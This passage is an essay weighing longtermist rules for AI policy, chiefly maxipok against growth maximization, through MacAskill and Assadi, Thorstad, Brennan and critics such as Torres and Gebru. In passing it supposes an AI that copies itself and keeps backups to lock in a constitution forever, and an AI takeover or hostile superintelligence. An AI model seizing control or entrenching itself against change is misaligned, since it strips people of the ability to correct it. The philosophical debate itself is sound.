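The world government example shows how sure someone would need to be. If Dichotomy were certainly true, the government would save 1% of the future and lose nothing. If *q* is the probability that its 5% harm never materializes, supporting it is worthwhile only if

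(1 − *q*) × 5% < 1%, and therefore *q* > 80%

A person who was 70% confident in Dichotomy should therefore oppose the government, even though they thought Dichotomy was probably true.

A defender of maxipok could reply that Dichotomy should get more weight than its probability alone suggests if the stakes are higher when it is true. Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that the best uses of resources are ten times as good as typical ones, and a 10% chance that they are a thousand times as good. The expected ratio is 109, and 100 of that comes from the less likely view.

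But this reasoning has no obvious stopping point. A 1% credence in a ratio of 100,000 would add another 1,000, and a 0.01% credence in a ratio of ten billion would add a million. The most extreme view would always determine the result, however unlikely it seemed. The reasoning also assumes that typical uses have the same value under every view. If we instead assume that the *best* future has the same value under every view, the extreme views get no extra weight. Philosophers have not agreed on how to compare value across moral theories, so this reasoning is a weak basis for ignoring trajectory impact.

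### Which changes would last?

Someone can reject Dichotomy and still defend maxipok by arguing that the effects of everything except an existential catastrophe fade with time. Empires, wars and revolutions have transformed societies, but their effects might be gone in a million years.

This objection matters a great deal in the world government example. If the future lasts a billion years, a 5% loss outweighs a 1% risk of extinction only if the loss lasts more than 200 million years. A dictatorship that lasted 10,000 years would be horrible, but it would reduce the future's total value by much less than the risk it removed.

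MacAskill and Assadi think some changes could last that long. They call it lock-in when a civilization enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, and they consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. They describe two ways it could happen.

AGI is one way a government could keep the same laws for as long as it had energy. Human rulers die, and their successors often want something else. An AI that enforced a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and compare itself with the original to check that its goals had not changed.

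The other is through space settlement. A group that held a star system might be able to defend it against a much richer attacker, because the distances are so large. The defenders could surround themselves with dust clouds that damage incoming ships, or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If defence is that much easier than attack, whoever first settles each system might keep it forever, making the original division of the galaxy permanent.

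Temporary power could become permanent by either route. A dictator might seize control for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and still be in charge when AGI arrives.

Both routes depend on technology that nobody has built. The forum commenter who thought division could support Dichotomy also doubted that even an AI with fixed goals would behave the same way forever, because new evidence could change its understanding of the concepts in those goals. An AI told to protect "freedom" might come to understand the word differently. MacAskill and Assadi also judge lock-in to be at least as likely as extinction, without deriving that estimate from a model. Still, doubts about lock-in would have to be strong to justify maxipok in their example, because a 20% chance that the harm lasts is enough to cancel the gain in safety.

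If only survival had lasting effects, maxipok would also be the wrong rule, because existential catastrophe includes more than extinction. The right rule would be to maximize the probability that a civilization of human origin survives. MacAskill and Assadi note that this rule would not support work on aligning AI with human values, since an AI takeover might leave a civilization of machines.

### Is the criticism aimed at the right rule?

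Bostrom anticipated part of the criticism. In a 2013 reply to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, which MacAskill and Assadi quote, he wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. He called it "a less useful tool for thinking about our choices" if many plausible futures lie in between. He added that in some scenarios global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously, and the value of the future might vary with them.

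But he added that existential risk already covers many changes of trajectory, because getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state counts as an existential catastrophe. A permanent tyranny that destroyed most of the future's value would therefore count against the world government under maxipok too. MacAskill and Assadi avoid this reply by setting the loss at only 5%.

In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt develops the point into a weaker form of Dichotomy. He suggests that *most* lock-ins that predictably move us away from the best outcomes would themselves be existential catastrophes, because they leave a future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. He accepts some exceptions, such as a universe divided equally between a civilization that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

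How well maxipok works depends on how common the exceptions are and how much value they destroy. If nine in ten harmful lock-ins destroy 95% of the future's value and the tenth destroys 5%, the severe ones account for more than 99% of the expected loss, so focusing only on existential catastrophes misses almost none of it. If instead half destroy 95% and half destroy 50%, and the milder half don't count as existential catastrophes, maxipok misses about a third of the expected loss. Nobody has data that could show which case is closer to the truth.

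Widening the definition would not solve the problem. If a permanent loss of 5% counted as an existential catastrophe, maxipok would treat it as no better than extinction, and its followers would have to accept a 90% risk of extinction to avoid a certain loss of 5%. Any rule that sorts futures into OK and not OK makes mistakes of this kind when many futures fall near the dividing line.

Cotton-Barratt also objects that MacAskill and Assadi criticize a stronger claim than Bostrom made. Bostrom called maxipok at best a rule of thumb. Under MacAskill and Assadi's precise version, no action that is close to the best overall can fall far short on existential impact. That version can be refuted just by showing that some actions are better than the ones maxipok recommends. Before giving up a rule of thumb, Cotton-Barratt would want practical guidance for finding those better actions and an argument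 that people who looked for them would do better than people who followed maxipok. He thinks the paper offers useful suggestions but doesn't make that argument.

In place of maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi propose working on "grand challenges", events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. These include the first global institutions, the legal rights of digital minds and the allocation of resources in space. Reducing the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would also meet the threshold, so the proposal adds to the list of priorities without removing anything important.

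Maximizing trajectory impact is much harder to apply as a rule, though. Estimating the trajectory impact of a constitution requires some view of which societies are better, while estimating whether a vaccine programme lowers the risk of extinction does not. One commenter argued that this also makes cooperation harder, because the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but are much less likely to agree on which values to make permanent. Maxipok may therefore be the better rule for agreements between rivals, even if it leaves out some of what matters.

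### Delay can change who is in charge

The laboratory's choice may change if it considers the future's trajectory, meaning how good the future is if humanity survives. The table sets the value of a surviving future at 100 if the laboratory deploys now, and assumes that waiting could make that future permanently 5% better or worse. The loss from ten fewer years of growth is too small to show in the table.

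| Choice | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value of a surviving future | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 95% | 100 | 95 |
| Wait, with no effect on the trajectory | 99% | 100 | 99 |
| Wait, and use the time to make better decisions | 99% | 105 | 104 |
| Wait, under controls that concentrate power for good | 99% | 95 | 94 |

Maxipok recommends waiting in all of the last three rows. Under a full calculation, the case for waiting is more than twice as strong if the delay improves the future by 5%, but the calculation favors not waiting if the delay makes the future more than about 4% worse.

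Delay might improve the future because it gives people time to think before AI makes some decisions irreversible. MacAskill and Assadi mention international agreements on AI regulation, or limits on computing power, as ways to gain that time. People could then debate what rights digital minds should have or who should control AGI. This is a reason to wait even if the extra years would make the AI no safer.

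The same limits on computing power could also do harm. Verdon warns of a tyranny created to enforce a pause, and that risk matters even if the tyranny would fall well short of an existential catastrophe. If enforcing the delay had a one in five chance of making the future permanently 20% worse, the expected loss would cancel the four percentage points of safety.

Deploying now could also concentrate power, because the first company or government with advanced AI might gain lasting power over everyone else. MacAskill and Assadi recommend distributing power so that no single country or company dominates the institutions that govern AGI. The relevant question is whether a pause would concentrate power more than a race would. When Verdon argues against a pause, he considers only how the pause would concentrate power, although he also fears a large gap in AI power.

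Careful design can make a delay less dangerous. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major treaties, particularly on digital rights and space resources, should expire unless governments renew them. A similar clause in an agreement to pause AI development would make it harder for a temporary authority to become permanent. It would also partly answer the accelerationists' complaint that restrictions outlast the reasons for them. But the pause might then lapse before the AI was safe.

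Concern for civilization's trajectory can also be a reason to make decisions sooner. If democratic governments were losing influence, for instance, waiting might leave the important decisions to dictators. MacAskill and Assadi therefore speak of postponing or accelerating irreversible decisions, depending on who would make them and how.

### Growth for whom, and for what?

MacAskill and Assadi don't discuss growth maximization, but their objection applies to it more strongly. The value of a future depends on how many resources its inhabitants control and how well they use them, but growth maximization counts only the resources. A civilization that captured 10³⁸ watts and used them as well as possible would create 100 times as much value as one that captured 10³⁹ watts and used them a thousandth as well. A growth maximizer would prefer the second civilization because it captures ten times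 as much energy.

Maxipok at least excludes futures that lose nearly everything of value, while growth maximization accepts them as long as energy use keeps growing. In the world government example, a growth maximizer who looks a billion years ahead would approve of the government for the same reason as a follower of maxipok, provided that it captured as much energy as a free society would. The growth maximizer would approve even if the government made the future 95% worse.

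Accelerationists would strongly oppose such a government. Their opposition is consistent with growth maximization if they think central control always slows growth, as Verdon and Andreessen argue it does because planners can't know enough. But that is a claim about economics, and advanced AI might make it false by giving planners far more knowledge. Verdon also rejected an AI-powered tyranny without reference to how fast it would grow, so his objection relies on the value of freedom, which growth maximization leaves out.

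The two rules also lead to different policies on space. MacAskill and Assadi suggest a temporary ban on claiming or settling territory beyond Earth, so that people can first agree on how to divide it. By Ord's estimate, a 100-year ban would put about one 50-millionth of the reachable galaxies out of range. A growth maximizer might regard the ban as pure waste, but it would be worthwhile if it improved the use of the remaining galaxies by more than 0.000002%, provided that everyone obeyed it and it eventually ended.

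If some groups ignored the ban, the others would have a reason to hurry. If the first settlers can easily defend and keep what they take, a group with good values that stops to deliberate could permanently lose its share to one that doesn't. This is a better argument for speed than the one from growth maximization, because it depends on what the group would do with the resources. But each group is likely to think its own values are the good ones, and if all of them speed up equally, none gains a larger share and all have less time to make their technology safe.

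## What is left of both rules if the cosmic stakes are doubted?

A hundred-year ban on settling space loses almost nothing if civilization has a billion years ahead of it. Most of the calculations so far have assumed a future of that length, and both camps rely on something like it when they appeal to space settlement. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that people who think humanity is in great danger can't simply assume such a future. He grants that future people count in full and that expected value is the right way to compare options, and objects only to the numbers used in the calculations.

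### A danger that returns every century

Thorstad starts with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Multiplying the value of each century by the chance that humanity survives to the end of it, and adding up the results, gives the expected value of the future:

*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*

If *r* is 10%, the whole future is worth nine centuries.

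If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* but leaves every later century as dangerous as before, the gain is *f* × *v*. Lowering the risk from 10% to 9% removes a tenth of it, so the value of the future rises by a tenth of a century's value, from 9 centuries' worth to 9.1. Even removing this century's risk completely would add only one century's worth, because the survivors would face the same danger again in the next.

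If the risk is the same in every century, a higher risk makes reducing it less valuable, because the expected future is shorter. This reverses the usual argument for more work on existential risk, which begins by saying that the risk is high. If every century carried the one-in-six risk that Ord estimates for this one, the future would be worth only five centuries. A reduction of a tenth of a percentage point is worth half a century if the risk is 0.2%, but a hundred times less if it is 20%.

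Safety is worth more if later centuries will be better than this one, though the increase is smaller than you might expect. If humanity began spreading through space in all directions today, the value of each century might grow with the cube of time. One percentage point of safety would then be worth about 540 centuries like this one. But if the first starships were a thousand years away, the chance that anyone survived to launch them would be only about a third.

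A constant existential risk would undermine maxipok, taken literally, more than a less valuable future would. The chance of avoiding existential catastrophe for a billion years would be practically zero whatever anyone did this century, so the rule would have almost nothing left to maximize. The Kardashev future would also be unlikely, since humanity would have only a 20% chance of surviving the 1,550 years or so it would take for energy use growing at 2% a year to match the Sun's output.

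The laboratory should still wait. If other dangers carry a 10% risk each century whatever the laboratory does, civilization can expect to last about 950 years. By the earlier break-even formula, removing four percentage points of risk then justifies a delay of up to 38 years. At 20% a century, the limit is 18 years. Deploying at once is better than waiting ten years only if the recurring risk is above about a third per century. But at a 10% recurring risk, the gain from waiting ten years is less than four times the loss, compared with four million times when the future lasted a billion years.

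### Will the danger pass?

Thorstad thinks cutting the risk has astronomical value only if the risk soon falls very low and stays there. The table applies his formula to the same cut, from 10% to 9% this century. It shows the cut's value in centuries, depending on how long the 10% risk lasts and what level of risk follows.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
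|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.01% | 90 | 39 | 0.7 |
| One in a million | 9,000 | 3,900 | 57 |

A future with an expected length of a billion years requires a risk of about one in ten million per century. Thorstad illustrates why the length of the dangerous period matters with the example of a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long life follows, the person should do almost anything to stay safe. But someone who faces it for a year will almost certainly die anyway, and might as well enjoy today.

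Carl Sagan, the astronomer who popularized the idea that the danger will pass, hoped that humanity's wisdom would catch up with its power. Ord adds that civilization as a whole might acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad questions whether these virtues would reduce risk enough. A country with 5% of the world's people already has a twentieth of humanity's stake in survival, so uniting every country would multiply that country's reason to act by 20 at most. That would help, but the reductions in risk required in the table are a thousandfold or more.

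Aschenbrenner's argument that richer societies will buy more safety is more detailed, and Thorstad considers it among the best. He objects that in the 2020 version the danger comes from consumption, while the risks people fear most, from AI and engineered viruses, come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model avoids this objection but still assumes a planner who spends the right amount on safety. Thorstad doubts that real governments will do so, since each country would prefer the others to pay. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it.

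Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at about one in 10,000 per century. A few colonists on Mars could hardly stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. The distance between stars might offer better protection, because news of a disaster could arrive years before the disaster itself. But settling other star systems is many millennia away, too late to make the dangerous period short.

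Thorstad deliberately leaves out the further possibility that matters most to both camps, which is that AI itself will end the danger. Ord put the risk from AI at one in ten, so if humanity removed that risk and nothing else changed, a risk of about 7% would remain. At 7% a century, the future is worth only 13 centuries. To end the danger, a safe AI would also have to prevent engineered pandemics, wars and dangers from later inventions for millions of years. Bostrom has suggested that a single power might manage this with AI's help, but such a power could also become the permanent tyranny that Verdon fears.

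So anyone who cites the cosmic stakes has to expect some lasting protection from existential risk, whether they want advanced AI sooner or safer. That protection must also be very reliable because, as Thorstad points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), a 10% risk in one generation lowers humanity's chance of survival about as much as a one-in-a-million risk in each of 100,000 generations.

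Expected value also counts unlikely futures, so a defender doesn't have to be confident that the danger will pass. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk falls to one in ten million per century after two dangerous centuries. The cut from 10% to 9% is then worth about 900 centuries, even if the other 99% adds almost nothing. This is a fair reply, since it would be hard to justify more than 99% confidence that lasting safety is impossible.

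### How many people would there be?

Thorstad's second paper also questions how much is at stake. In 2013 Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives. He concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that this holds only if humanity, once saved, survives the whole billion years. Even a one in 100 million chance of that would require the risk per century to be below about two in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than many longtermists think it is now.

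Removing one danger is also worth less when others remain. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that, on their most favourable model, a $250 billion programme against biological threats could save a year of life for between 13 cents and $5. Thorstad revises this estimate by assuming a total risk of 20% a century and counting only the protection the programme gives this century. The cost per year of life then rises to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

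His last correction concerns birth rates. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Groups that have many children might reverse the decline, but Thorstad notes that birth rates are falling in those groups too. The projection has little bearing on simulated minds, which could copy themselves, so it weakens Bostrom's biological estimate far more than his main one.

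### The pull of tiny probabilities

The reply to Thorstad works with a 1% chance of a long, safe future, but it would work with almost any chance if that future were large enough. Bostrom's main estimate implies 10⁴⁵ lives over a billion years, so a one in 10³⁰ chance of saving them is worth 10¹⁵ lives, over 100,000 times the number of people alive. By that reckoning, a government could justify killing a billion people to reduce the risk of extinction by one part in 10³⁰.

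Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanaticism, and its best-known example is Pascal's mugging. A stranger without a weapon asks for your wallet and promises you a huge reward tomorrow. You don't believe him, but however small a probability you give his promise, he can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

Maxipok avoids one form of the problem, because its followers would not gamble the galaxy they have for a chance of more. But taken literally, it ranks any reduction in existential risk, however tiny, above every benefit to people alive today. This is one more reason to treat it only as a rule of thumb, as Bostrom intended.

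Cosmic arguments for speed are equally open to doubt. A one in 20 trillion chance that humanity's end date is fixed was enough to make a head start worthwhile for a growth maximizer. If an accelerationist added a one in a trillion chance that aliens will claim the galaxies if we delay, and an opponent invented an equally unlikely disaster caused by haste, the decision would depend on which of them claimed the larger stakes.

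Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, answers that people who worry about AI don't reason this way. They generally expect advanced AI well before 2100 and think it could easily go wrong. Hardly anyone is devoting their life to a one-in-a-billion chance. The laboratory's four percentage points are not a tiny probability either, although a single researcher's contribution to them might be.

Brennan also says that philosophers sympathetic to longtermism treat Pascal's mugging as a paradox to solve. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown why this is difficult. Suppose you would give up a guaranteed good for a 99.9% chance of one ten times as large, and would accept the same trade each time it was offered. After 10,000 trades, you would have about a one in 22,000 chance of an enormous prize and otherwise get nothing. To avoid this result, you must either refuse a tenfold gain at some point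 because of a slight extra risk, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

Many people stop following the argument before it leads to extreme conclusions. Brennan calls this getting off the "crazy train". They have good reason to stop, because someone who concludes that a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction justifies a genocide is far more likely to have made a mistake than to be right. Brennan admits, though, that nobody has found a principled place to stop.

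### Critics of both camps

Some critics reject the cosmic aim itself. In Truthdig, Torres calls the quarrel between accelerationists and longtermists a "family dispute". On a map of ideologies five feet wide, Torres would put the two camps an inch apart, with researchers who study AI's present harms three feet away. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru call the shared outlook TESCREAL, after transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These overlapping movements are concerned with remaking humanity and its future through reason and technology.

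Torres has good evidence for the resemblance. MacAskill has written that if future people are well off enough, a civilization twice as large is twice as good. Ord proposed adding a level to the Kardashev scale, at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, described himself as a "doomer" who was "basically e/acc" about everything except human-level AI.

Gebru and Torres trace the drive to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. They argue that the movement's prejudices survive among people building AGI, and that talk of safety and benefiting humanity helps companies escape responsibility for causing harm and concentrating power. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can test such systems for safety. On their view, the laboratory was wrong to start building AGI, whatever launch date it chooses.

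The science writer Adam Becker attacks the same vision in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. According to Hachette's description of the book, he finds the promise of trillions of people living in space "wildly implausible" and often immoral. The Space Review quotes his remark that "Mars would make Antarctica look like Tahiti". He also argues that energy is finite and growth can't continue forever, according to Worth's *The Risks of Silicon Valley’s Grand Visions*.

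That last point refutes Andreessen's claim that technology allows endless growth, but it doesn't affect Bostrom's estimate, which is finite. The hardships of Mars are a stronger objection to early human colonies than to colonization by machines, though they also show how much both camps take for granted.

The shared premise explains why both camps treat AI as the most important technology in history and regard permanent stagnation as a disaster. It also fits the earlier finding that a growth maximizer who looks far enough ahead makes the same choice as a follower of maxipok, unless they disagree about the danger from AI or about machine successors.

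But many people in each camp don't need the premise of a vast future in space. Andreessen's appeal to present lives would still apply if nobody ever left the Earth, and so would the fear of being killed by AI. Brennan compares the camps' common assumptions to Republicans' and Democrats' shared belief in elections, and points out that many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. If an idea came from eugenics, that would be a reason to examine it closely, but it would not show whether an AI is safe.

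Verdon accepts part of the comparison. Torres quotes him as saying that the two movements "align on quite a few things" but optimize for different goals, and that stories of AI doom are fictitious. Brennan, defending the other side, replies that Torres's alternative would also demand sacrifices, since Torres has called for slowing or completely halting technological innovation. For most of history only half of all children reached age 15, compared with 96% today, and Brennan credits technology and growth for much of the progress.

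### The dispute without the stars

Even if we count only people alive today, the laboratory's machine might still kill eight billion people. Each percentage point of that risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Thorstad cites an estimate that bed nets against malaria save a life for about $5,000. At that price, it would be worth spending $400 billion to reduce the risk by one percentage point. He accepts that some work on existential risk may be justified by its benefits to people alive today.

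Withholding cures is also terrible, and the earlier comparison of 320 million expected deaths from deploying now with 600 million deaths during the wait left out how many years each person would lose. People killed by the AI would lose about 40 years on average. Even if the AI prevented every other death from the first day, deploying now would save more years of life only if the people it rescued gained more than 21 years on average. Most people who die are old, so better treatments for single diseases might not add that many years, but halting ageing would.

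With such numbers, neither side can dismiss the other's losses as negligible. Smaller disasters also matter more. Under maxipok, an accident that killed 800 million people would still be an OK outcome if civilization could recover. If we count only people alive today, a 20% chance of that accident is as bad as two percentage points of extinction risk, so the laboratory would have to include it in its decision.
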